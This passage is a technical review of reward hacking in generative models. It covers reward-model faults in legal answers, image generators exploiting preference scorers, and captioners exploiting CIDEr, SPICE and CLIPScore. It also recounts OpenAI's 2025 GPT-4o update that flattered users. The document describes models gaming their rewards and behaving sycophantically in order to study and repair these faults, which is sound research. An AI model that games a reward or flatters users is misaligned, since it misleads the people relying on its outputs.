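Here p is the largest expected chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises further above the result of optimising an arbitrary reward. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary reward gives about 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. A pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would provide far too few.

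The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Reward models work only because similar outputs tend to have similar quality, so the figure can't be applied directly to captions. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising across similar outcomes would not help much, because an agent that can't achieve one often can't achieve the others either. They prove this only for the extreme case where all outcomes in a group have exactly the same value.

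The reassuring result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that even a proxy with very little information can be useful under the right amount of optimisation pressure. For any positive number of bits, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty together produce a better policy than the best one available without information. The only condition is that equally good uninformed policies must sometimes differ in how well they turn out. However, the theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

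The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives a more practical form of the same idea. Pressure here is 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. For a given image, the rate at which average quality changes with pressure equals the covariance between proxy score and quality among the captions the generator currently writes. If this covariance is positive at the start, some optimisation must raise average quality. Quality stops rising when the covariance reaches zero, which happens in the earlier length example when captions cluster around 25 words.

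## What generators exploit in scorers of text and images

Training strengthens whatever features a scorer rewards, whether or not they improve the output. The best-known examples in text are length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user. In images, they include strong colours and decorative light effects.

### Faults in text that reward models miss

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained chatbots on a reward that depended only on length and got most of the improvement they had obtained with a reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which reward models favoured particular formatting, concrete detail or agreement with the user's stated beliefs.

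When a bad answer outscores a good one but is also longer and more polished, it is hard to tell which feature raised its score. Liu and colleagues therefore built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with one good answer and one that has a particular fault. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy or compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, using drafts by language models and samples from existing legal tests. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students checked the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. In one pair, about a tenant who withheld rent, the bad answer gives similar advice but adds unsupported legal citations.

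The bad answers in these legal pairs are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so length can explain little of the result. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether a scorer can identify answers that follow the instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. The models gave the good answer the higher score in 68% to 84% of pairs. Accuracy varied much more between individual faults. For seven of the thirteen faults, the table shows the percentage of pairs that the worst and best models got right, and the average over all eight models.

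| Fault in the bad answer | Worst model | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "likely" removed | 21 | 60 | 77 |
| One part of a legal test left out | 46 | 62 | 79 |
| Fluent answer to a similar but different question | 45 | 67 | 90 |
| Extra citations that don't support the point | 46 | 71 | 96 |
| Invented court cases | 34 | 77 | 98 |
| Reasoning bent towards what the user wants | 51 | 84 | 99 |
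| Burden of proof reversed | 87 | 97 | 100 |

A result near 50% suggests that the fault has little consistent effect on the score. The 21% for removed hedges is worse, because it means GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the overconfident answer the higher score in nearly four out of five pairs. Training a chatbot on its scores would tend to remove words such as "likely" even where the law is uncertain. Most of the models were much better at giving lower scores to reasoning that favoured the user.

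Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter model got 80% of all pairs right, while one with 3 billion got 83%. Liu and colleagues did not train a generator on any of these scores, so the benchmark shows which weaknesses exist but not how quickly a generator would learn to exploit them.

### Repairing a reward model by editing its last layer

Liu and colleagues also propose a repair, called HARVE, that changes only the layer that produces the score. In the reward models they tested, this layer multiplies each number in the model's internal vector h by a weight and adds up the results:

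score = w · h

HARVE starts with the three or four legal faults that a reward model handles worst. For each fault, it takes the training pairs that the model gets wrong, subtracts the good answer's vector from the bad answer's, and averages the differences. The average points in a direction that the model rewards when it makes this mistake. The method then reduces the weights along all these directions:

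new w = w − α × (the part of w that lies along these directions)

Suppose there is only one such direction, and the original weight along it is 0.4. A bad answer that lies 2 units further along it than the good answer gains 0.8 points. With α = 1, the weight becomes 0 and the gain disappears. With α = 1.25, the weight becomes −0.1, and the bad answer loses 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, so their edit turns the unearned reward into a penalty.

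The repair needs little data, as each direction comes from 3 to 20 pairs, and it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21 percentage points on the targeted faults, although their results for individual models average 24. HARVE also beat ordinary further training on the same pairs mixed with general preference data. They say that accuracy on the other faults improved for all eight models, but their detailed results show small declines for three of them, by up to 1.9 points. Seven of the eight models improved on RM-Bench, a separate test covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α.

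Liu and colleagues then checked whether HARVE was simply removing a preference for long, elaborate answers. They estimated a style direction by comparing the vectors of long and short good answers. It overlaps considerably with the directions HARVE removes, with an average cosine of 0.40. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the rest of HARVE's directions raised it by 5.3 and removing the complete directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that style and the specific fault work together. The accuracy measure may also contribute to the larger combined gain, since narrowing a bad answer's lead doesn't improve accuracy until the good answer overtakes it.

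HARVE needs examples of each fault in advance. A generator trained on the repaired score could still exploit features that the examples don't cover, and Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Oversaturated and dark images

HPSv2 is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. In their Pref-GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues used it to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160. Training with UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, but their quality declined more gradually.

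Training on HPSv2 also made the images match their prompts less well. On UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each requirement in a prompt separately, the generator's score fell from 61.3 to 58.8. On GenEval, which checks for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, it fell from 62.9 to 59.3. Yet three learned scorers of image quality not used in the training rated the new images higher. The ImageReward score, for example, rose from 1.27 to 1.34. Such scorers probably share some biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence of better images.

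Pref-GRPO rewards images for winning pairwise comparisons instead of for their absolute scores. The generator makes eight images for each prompt, a judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. FLUX.1-dev trained this way reached 69.5 on UniGenBench, compared with 63.6 when trained on UnifiedReward's scores, and its images did not become dark or oversaturated. The comparisons increased scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

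The judge was also a different model, so Wang and colleagues tested the switch to wins separately by keeping UnifiedReward's scores and converting them into wins. This largely prevented the drift towards dark images, but the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The switch to wins therefore seems to explain much of the improvement in appearance, while the new judge explains most of the improvement in following prompts.

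Wang and colleagues attribute the greater stability to win rates being more spread out than the nearly tied scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread, so eight almost equivalent images still get a full-sized update. Win rates do limit how much one unusual image can gain. If an image scores far above seven similar ones, its advantage after the division is about 2.6 with raw scores but only about 1.5 with win rates, provided that no two images tie. An image in an exaggerated style can still win every comparison, but a larger lead no longer increases its advantage.

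### Distorted objects

Oversaturation comes from a scorer that rewards vivid colours too much. Images can also have flaws that a scorer doesn't detect at all. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and compared what went wrong. The rewards included HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the image; a combination of these two; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

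Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the required objects that scored lower for visual appeal. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave more balanced results, but the colours were still unrealistic.

Generators optimised for any of these rewards produced distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had labelled as free of such artefacts and one that contained them. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in only 53% of pairs. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a misshapen racket is still recognisable as a racket. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers they tested,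 favoured the clean image in only 68% of pairs, counting ties as half.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They improved the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images. After ArtifactReward reached 80% on the artefact pairs, they added it to each of the original rewards.

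With the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, training on HPSv2 alone lowered realism, as graded by GPT-4o, from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66 but lowered the grade for beauty to 0.58, from 0.65 with HPSv2 alone. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in beauty to less exaggerated colour. With the weaker 1-billion-parameter version, training on HPSv2 alone instead raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, and adding ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.58.

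### Newer image scorers

Newer scorers predict human choices more accurately, and training generators on them generally causes less damage or causes it later. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with a vision-language model and trained it on 1.5 million comparisons, which included real photographs and images from newer generators. On their test set, HPSv3 agreed with people on 76.9% of pairs, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each scorer for 300 steps, the generator often added pointless accessories and spots of light with HPSv2, but did so much less with HPSv3. They support this difference only with sample images.

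A longer experiment found that HPSv3 can be exploited too. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on HPSv3 and, in a matching run, on a new scorer, also called DiT-Reward, that they built from the image generator itself. Both runs included a KL penalty. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the images from the DiT-Reward run higher throughout, but visible reward hacking appeared in both runs at around step 1,020. Faces and objects became rigid and faced the viewer, and invented details accumulated. The HPSv2 run that collapsed near step 160 used a different generator and training settings, so these step counts don't show that HPSv3 lasts six times as long as HPSv2.

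*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to HPSv3 trained on newer images, including some produced during earlier reinforcement learning runs. The model also takes the generator's current stage of training as an input. As training continues, a generator's images become more alike and HPSv3's scores for them bunch together, so HPSv3++ was trained to keep its scores spread out. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels any uniform stretching, so the benefit must come from changes in the ranking of images or in the relative gaps between their scores.

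The table shows GenEval results for three generators trained for 500 steps on each scorer, with measurements every 100 steps:

| Generator | Scorer used in training | Start | Best result | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 (step 200) | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 (step 400) | 0.903 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 (step 100) | 0.803 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 (step 100) | 0.831 |
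| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 (step 500) | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 (step 300) | 0.968 |

HPSv3++ delayed the decline on FLUX.1-dev and made it smaller. On SDXL, it only made the decline smaller, and both versions ended below their starting point. On Qwen-Image, the strongest of the three generators, HPSv3++ gave a higher peak but slightly worse final images by this measure. In a separate comparison of Qwen-Image results on 100 prompts, twelve raters preferred HPSv3++ to HPSv3 in 77.5% of cases.

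GenEval checks only whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, so it misses many visual faults. The HPSv3++ paper reports that both scorers become more prone to reward hacking under aggressive training settings, and that milder settings reduce the visible difference between the two.

### When people prefer the wrong output

A bad output can get a high score because the scorer wrongly predicts what people would choose, or because it correctly predicts that they would choose the worse output. Showing people the same outputs can show which has happened. If people reject an output that scored well, training the scorer on more comparisons of that kind should help. If they choose it too, a scorer that predicts their choices more accurately will reproduce their mistake more closely.

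Much of the damage to images seems to come from errors in the scorer. Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward on the same mixture of human preferences as HPSv3, but the two scorers led to different faults. Generators optimised against HPSv3 produced images with too much saturation and contrast, while those optimised against DiT-Reward sometimes produced muted colours and faces that didn't belong in the picture. If these faults simply reflected the raters' taste, both scorers should have led to the same ones. Taste may still play a part, because people might prefer a slightly more vivid image to a dull one, and a scorer could wrongly extend that preference to extreme colours that few people had rated.

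RewardHackBench can't separate the two cases, because legal experts decided which answer was correct and nobody measured which one ordinary users would choose. A client might well prefer an answer without "likely" in it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one.

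On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

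Checks before the release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. A reward model that perfectly predicted the trial users' reactions would probably have favoured the update too.

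## Training captioners on captioning metrics

Researchers have used a series of captioning metrics as training rewards, usually switching to a newer metric because it matched human judgments better. Each new reward removed some faults from the captions and introduced others. Most of the experiments used self-critical training on MS-COCO photographs, which have about five human-written captions each, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

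### CIDEr and unfinished sentences

CIDEr represents a caption by a list of weights, one for each phrase of n words in it. Rare phrases get larger weights:

weight = count in the caption × ln(number of images / number of images whose human captions contain the phrase)

A single use of "fire hydrant" has a weight of 4.6 if the phrase appears in the human captions for one image in 100, and a single use of "in a" has a weight of 1.4 if it appears in those for one image in four. The metric computes the cosine between the machine caption's weights and those of each human caption. It averages the results over the human captions and over phrase lengths from one to four words, then multiplies by 10. Papers usually report the final average multiplied by another 100.

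CIDEr-D, the version usually used as a reward, also limits the credit for repeated phrases and penalises captions of the wrong length. It multiplies the cosine similarity between a machine caption and a human one by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in their lengths in words.

Under these rules, a captioner can raise its score by padding a short caption with common words. *Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) shows an example from a captioner trained on CIDEr, "a little girl holding a cat in a of a", which scored 1.48. A human caption for the same picture, "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat", scored 1.39. Without its last four words, the machine caption would have six words, and CIDEr-D would multiply its score against a ten-word human caption by 0.80. The extra words remove this penalty, and they are so common that they lower the score only slightly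 if they match nothing.

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found that 46% of their captioner's captions ended with phrases such as "with a" or "on a". Reinforcement learning had raised the captioner's CIDEr score from 89.8 to 101.8, but deleting these endings lowered it to 96.1, so nearly half of the gain came from meaningless words. Deleting them also lowered BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, so those metrics didn't expose the problem either. METEOR fell to 23.9, slightly below its score of 24.2 before reinforcement learning.

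To prevent such endings, Guo and colleagues let the captioner add a word during training only if the word completed a short sequence that occurs at least five times in the human captions. This cut its choice from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average and eliminated the bad endings. In 1,000 comparisons covering 200 images, people preferred the restricted captioner 400 times and the ordinary one 251 times, with 349 ties. Replacing the fixed list of sequences with a small language model also prevented bad endings and gave a CIDEr score of 105.9, about the same as the 105.7 for an unrestricted captioner of the same design that did produce them.

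In 2016, Rennie and colleagues had found a simpler remedy by counting the end of the sentence as a word. Human captions hardly ever end in "with a", so "with a" followed by the end of the sentence matches nothing, and its rarity gives it a large weight.

### SPICE and repeated facts

SPICE ignores wording and compares sets of facts. "A red bus on a street" contains four: there is a bus, there is a street, the bus is red, and the bus is on the street. Precision is the share of the machine caption's facts that also appear in the human captions, and recall is the share of the human captions' facts that the machine caption includes. The score combines the two:

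SPICE = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human captions contain ten facts, and three of the machine caption's four facts match. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.30, so the score is 0.43. Repeating a fact doesn't change the score, because a set contains each fact only once. Adding a new fact raises the score to 0.53 if it matches and lowers it to 0.40 if it doesn't. Guessing therefore raises the score on average if the guesses are right more than about a fifth of the time.

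Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a captioner on SPICE in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, and its captions became long and repetitive. For a picture of a fire engine, the captioner described a bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued until it reached the 30-word limit.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good metric has to give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. In their view, SPICE gives those captions high scores, but it also gives high scores to some that people don't consider good.

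A captioner trained on SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, scored lower on BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE than one trained on a mixture of those four metrics. Yet when people rated captions for 492 images, the share they found acceptable was 4 percentage points higher for the SPIDEr captioner. Both captioners did better than one trained only to predict the words of human captions, which produced acceptable captions for 38% of the images. Raters accepted 87% of human captions, far more than for any of the three captioners.

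Adding SPICE to the reward also discourages unfinished endings, because "in a" at the end of a caption can produce a fact that matches nothing in the reference captions. Li and colleagues found that the effect was small, with SPICE rising from 21.0 to 21.3 and CIDEr falling from 120.9 to 120.4. They preferred to keep human captions in the training. Their method takes one trial step towards a higher reward and another towards the human captions, then updates the captioner using the gradients at those two points. This raised SPICE to 21.7. In one example, the new captioner ended a list of bathroom fittings with "and a shower", while one trained on a simple sum of the two objectives stopped at "and a".

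### CLIPScore and the loss of grammar

CIDEr and SPICE give no credit for a true detail that the human captions omit. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues therefore trained a captioner on CLIPScore, hoping its captions would distinguish one picture from another.

The captioner trained on CLIPScore did well by some measures. When Cho and colleagues used CLIP to search the test images with each caption, the right image came first for 42.5% of its captions, compared with 20.9% for a captioner trained on CIDEr and 29.5% for human captions. CLIP also supplied the reward, so this test probably misses the same flaws. Cho and colleagues also asked people to list what was in the background of 1,000 pictures. Captions from the captioner trained on CLIPScore contained 20.8% of the listed words, compared with 13.1% for the one trained on CIDEr. However, a jumble of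 relevant words can do well on this test too. The captioner's CIDEr score fell from 110.3 before reinforcement learning to 11.2 afterwards.

The team's remedy was a second reward for grammar. They corrupted human captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder, together with a small added network, to estimate the probability g that a caption is an uncorrupted one. The new reward was:

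reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g

Suppose an ungrammatical caption has a CLIPScore of 0.86 and a g of 0.1, while a well-formed one has a CLIPScore of 0.79 and a g of 0.9. The well-formed caption gets the higher reward, 2.48 versus 1.82, despite its lower CLIPScore.

Training on this reward produced an average CLIPScore of 0.793 and a CIDEr score of 71.0. The captions kept much of their detail, and CLIP still found the right image for 35.8% of them. Ten people compared captions for each of 50 images. They preferred the new captions to those from a captioner trained on CIDEr by 51% to 31%, and to those from one trained only on word prediction by 49% to 42%. The team calls both preferences strong, but the second margin is small for a test with so few images.

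### PAC-S and Self-Cap

PAC-S uses the same cosine similarity as CLIPScore, but with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner data, including human captions and machine captions in a similar style. It agrees with human ratings better than CLIPScore does and has also proved less harmful as a reward. In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) tried both rewards and checked the captions with an automatic grammar classifier. The classifier accepted 73% of the captions after self-critical training on PAC-S but only 4% after training on CLIPScore. Even the PAC-S captions had obvious faults, such as one that repeated the word "rusty" six times when describing scissors.

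*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* proposes Self-Cap, which uses such faulty captions to fine-tune the scorer. The team trained two captioners, one on a version of CLIPScore and the other on a version of PAC-S, and collected their captions for the training images. They then fine-tuned CLIP to match each image to its human caption and not to any other caption in the batch. Each batch had 256 images and 768 captions, 512 of them from the two captioners. Finally, they trained a captioner on the fine-tuned scorer.

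The table compares Self-Cap with other ways of training the same kind of captioner. The last two rows are for direct CLIP-based optimisation (DiCO), which Moratelli and colleagues propose.

| Training | CLIPScore | PAC-S | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 0.755 | 0.830 | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| Self-critical, CIDEr | 0.757 | 0.833 | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| Self-critical, CLIPScore | 0.851 | 0.846 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
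| Self-critical, PAC-S | 0.810 | 0.870 | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-critical, Self-Cap | 0.800 | 0.861 | 81.4 | 2.6 |
| DiCO, CLIPScore | 0.825 | 0.858 | 81.7 | 1.9 |
| DiCO, PAC-S | 0.814 | 0.882 | 84.8 | 1.9 |

Self-Cap scored about 0.01 points lower on CLIPScore and PAC-S than training on PAC-S did, but it doubled CIDEr and halved the number of repeated words. The CIDEr gain may slightly overstate the improvement, because the repaired scorer was trained on MS-COCO's human captions and may have rewarded their style, which CIDEr also rewards.

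A captioner's real mistakes were much more useful for this repair than invented ones. When the team used only human captions that they had corrupted at random, the final captioner's CIDEr was 41.2, no better than with ordinary PAC-S. Captions from the PAC-S captioner alone gave 78.9, and those from both exploiting captioners gave 81.4. Adding the corrupted captions to this last set lowered the result to 60.4.

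Invented mistakes can still be useful for training a separate grammar score, as they were for Cho and colleagues. With the same image encoder as Self-Cap, their captioner had almost the same CIDEr score (71.0 compared with 72.0) and repeated fewer words (1.5 repetitions per caption compared with 2.7).

### Direct CLIP-based optimisation

DiCO leaves the metric alone and changes the training. It adapts direct preference optimisation, with the metric choosing between captions in place of a person. The captioner writes five captions for each image, and the metric picks a winner. Training then makes the winner more likely relative to the four losers. If s is the implicit score from direct preference optimisation, the loss is:

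loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(s(winner) − weighted average of s(losers))))

Losing captions get more weight in the average the further they score below the winner. With the setting Moratelli and colleagues chose, a caption 0.02 points behind the winner gets about 20 times the weight of one 0.01 points behind. Very small differences in the metric can therefore determine which losing caption is suppressed most during training.

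DiCO kept captions much more fluent than self-critical training did. After DiCO training on PAC-S, the grammar classifier accepted 96% of the captions. DiCO also reached a higher PAC-S score than self-critical training, but that comparison depends on when training stopped. For each run, the team kept the checkpoint that scored best on a variant of the reward that also uses human captions. For self-critical training on PAC-S, this was the checkpoint after the first pass through the data. Further training would have raised PAC-S but made the captions worse.

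The coefficient β in the implicit score again sets how far the captioner can move from its starting point. Higher values kept CIDEr above 100 but gave smaller gains in CLIPScore and PAC-S. The team chose 0.2 as a compromise, so the lower CIDEr in the table is partly deliberate. Some of the drop may also occur because the captioner includes true details that the human captions omit.

People compared DiCO's captions with those of other captioners on 1,000 images, judging which would be more helpful to someone who couldn't see the picture. Counting ties as half, they chose captions from self-critical training on PAC-S over DiCO's 45% of the time. They chose those from Cho and colleagues' captioners 41% of the time with the grammar reward and 11% with CLIPScore alone. The faults that come from training on PAC-S seem to bother people much less than those from CLIPScore. However, the comparison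 did not include the captioner that DiCO started from, so it doesn't show whether people liked the captions better after training than before.

### The Cobra Effect study

Ma and colleagues named their study of five reference-free metrics after the cobra bounty. All five correlate well with human ratings, and the team trained a captioner on each to expose its faults. The first two were CLIPScore and BLIPScore, which works the same way but replaces CLIP with BLIP, another image-text model. The third, UMIC, comes from a model fine-tuned to tell human captions from artificially altered ones. The other two were versions of InfoMetIC, which also accounts for wrong words in a caption and parts of the image the caption leaves out.

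The captioner first learned to predict human captions in 15 passes through 113,287 training images, then had 20 passes of self-critical training. On 5,000 test images, its starting scores were 110.5 for CIDEr and 27.4 for METEOR. These are the results for each reward:

| Metric used as reward | Its score before | Its score after | CIDEr after | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 |
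| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC+ | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 |

As the five rewards rose, CIDEr fell by 38% to 68%. A lower CIDEr doesn't by itself prove that the captions got worse, but reading them leaves little doubt. Ma and colleagues found incoherence or excessive repetition in nearly all the test captions. For example, the captioner trained on CLIPScore mentioned the rug twice and the white ball three times in a single sentence about a picture of a dog.

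METEOR barely reflected the damage, falling by only 0.1 points for the captioner trained on CLIPScore. It gives more weight to covering the words in the human captions than to avoiding extra ones, so repetition lowers the score only slightly. Someone who checked these captioners with METEOR alone could have concluded that the training was almost harmless.

Optimising CLIPScore did less damage here than in the other two experiments, where CIDEr fell to 11.2 and 1.1. CLIPScore also rose less, by 3.7 points on this scale compared with about 10 in the other two. The captioners and training settings differed, but the smaller rise suggests that this captioner was under less optimisation pressure.

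### Retraining CLIPScore on the faulty captions

Ma and colleagues then repaired CLIPScore in much the same way as Self-Cap. For each training image, they took one human caption and one from a captioner that had exploited the metric. They retrained CLIP to match the image to the human caption and not to the faulty one or to captions of other images. In their outline of the procedure, they keep both of CLIP's encoders fixed and change only the final layers that map images and text into the shared space. For comparison, they also fine-tuned CLIP on the human captions alone.

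To test the repair, they built Flaws Caption, a set of 5,000 images, each with five human captions and five flawed ones. A metric succeeds on an image if it gives its highest score to a human caption, so guessing would get 50%. The original CLIPScore got 55.2% and the version with ordinary fine-tuning got 56.3%, while the repaired version got 96.6%. UMIC and the basic InfoMetIC did worse than guessing, at 31.3% and 31.8%.

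The test probably contains the faults that the metric has just learned to reject, which makes the result of 96.6% less impressive. The paper doesn't explain how the team made the flawed captions, but it introduces the test because an older collection lacks the faults found in the reinforcement learning experiments. The test also has five flawed captions per image, and those experiments used five metrics, so each exploiting captioner may have supplied one. If the test does contain those faults, it shows that the repaired metric recognises familiar kinds of fault in new captions, but provides little evidence about other kinds.

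On Flickr8k-Expert, the repair raised CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings from 53.5 to 56.3, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 57.4. Ma and colleagues say the repair did no better because this collection doesn't contain the faults they repaired. That explains why the repair brought no extra benefit, but not why it did slightly worse. The repair may have done a little harm, or the 1.1-point difference may be noise.

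Training a captioner on the repaired metric is a harder test, because training could expose new faults. Ma and colleagues did this and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, rate captions from eight captioners on a scale they report as 0 to 100. The captioner trained on the repaired metric scored 5.7 points higher than the one trained only on word prediction, and 8.9 points higher than the one trained on the metric with ordinary fine-tuning. The metric with ordinary fine-tuning correlated better with people's judgements, but training on it made captions about 3 points worse than training on word prediction alone. One of those captions, for a cutting board, repeated the word "wooden" dozens of times.

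In this comparison, a scorer's correlation with human ratings was a poor guide to its value as a reward. The evidence is limited because GPT-4V was the only judge and its prompt specifically mentioned repetition. The prompt also appears to list the eight captioners in the same order every time, which could favour some of them. The study covers only one round of repair, so it doesn't show whether longer training would lead to new ways of exploiting the repaired metric.

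### Learning from human ratings of captions

All the rewards so far come from formulas or from models that learned to match images with text. Some researchers have instead used people's judgements of machine captions. An early example is *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), which combined ordinary captioning metrics with a reward from a network trained on human feedback. The network rewarded individual phrases, so a good phrase could earn credit even in a caption with mistakes elsewhere.

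In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019), Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues used about 130,000 rated captions left over from evaluations of earlier captioners. For each caption, ten people had said whether it was good for its image, and the rating was the share who said yes. The researchers first trained a model to predict the ratings and then trained a captioner on its predictions, an approach that later became standard for chatbots. The rating model gave high scores to some severely malformed captions because its training data contained nothing like them.

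Their alternative dispenses with the rating model. The captioner trains only on captions that people have rated, and each caption's effect on the update depends on this weight:

weight = (p_captioner(caption) / p_sampling(caption)) × (rating − baseline)

The ratio corrects for drawing captions from a fixed collection instead of from the captioner. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, a caption rated 0.75 becomes more likely and one rated 0.25 becomes less likely. If the captioner is twice as likely to write a caption as the sampling procedure is to draw it, the update doubles in either direction. Unrated captions have no effect.

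This approach leaves no learned scorer to exploit, but it also can't penalise a fault that no rated caption contains. Sharma and colleagues reduced that risk by continuing to train the captioner on word prediction, using about 3.3 million captioned images. They report that raters who had not supplied the training ratings found its captions better on 1,000 new images. Side-by-side human comparisons on several aspects of quality supported the same conclusion.

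Moratelli and colleagues later tested a reward model trained on human ratings, which is the captioning reward most similar to Polos in these experiments. They combined three collections with about 50,000 rated captions for 3,500 images. They sampled pairs of captions for the same image and trained a modified copy of the captioner to predict which one had the higher rating. They then trained the captioner on this reward with PPO.

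CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 57.9, CLIPScore fell from 0.758 to 0.745, and CLIP retrieved the right image for fewer of the captions. Moratelli and colleagues suggest that the cause was too few ratings. The kind of captions may also have mattered, since two of the three collections come from Flickr8k, whose captions lack the typical faults of machine-written ones.

In the same experiment, replacing the reward model with CLIPScore while still using PPO lowered CIDEr to 2.3 and CLIPScore itself from 0.758 to 0.732. PAC-S also fell when it was the reward. Reward hacking should raise the score being optimised, so these two runs look more like failures of the training procedure. The run with human ratings may have failed for the same reason. Without the reward model's own scores before and after training, we can't tell from the drop in CIDEr whether the captioner exploited the reward or never learned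 to increase it.

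## Training captioners on the verdicts of vision-language judges

The captions in those experiments were single sentences. Developers now often want a paragraph or more, because they use captions to train vision-language models and image generators, and a long description can cover every object, colour and piece of visible text. Paying people to write such descriptions is expensive. Huang and colleagues, who developed the captioning method RubiCap, put the price of commercial annotation at $5 to $10 per image.

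The older rewards also work badly on long captions. Two accurate 200-word descriptions may share few phrases, so word overlap is a poor measure of quality. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 preferred a trained captioner's descriptions to those of its starting version 71% of the time, yet the BLEU score, which measures word overlap, fell from 8.1 to 7.5. CLIPScore ignores the end of a long caption because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). A vision-language judge can process the whole caption alongside the image, so researchers began using these judges to give captions an overall score and training captioners to raise it.

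### Two judges with opposite biases

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained the same captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on each of two judges, using GRPO with a KL penalty. One judge was UnifiedReward, which its developers had trained as a reward model. The other was an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prompted but not trained to judge. Both received almost the same instructions, to rate each caption from 1 to 5 for how comprehensively and accurately it described the image.

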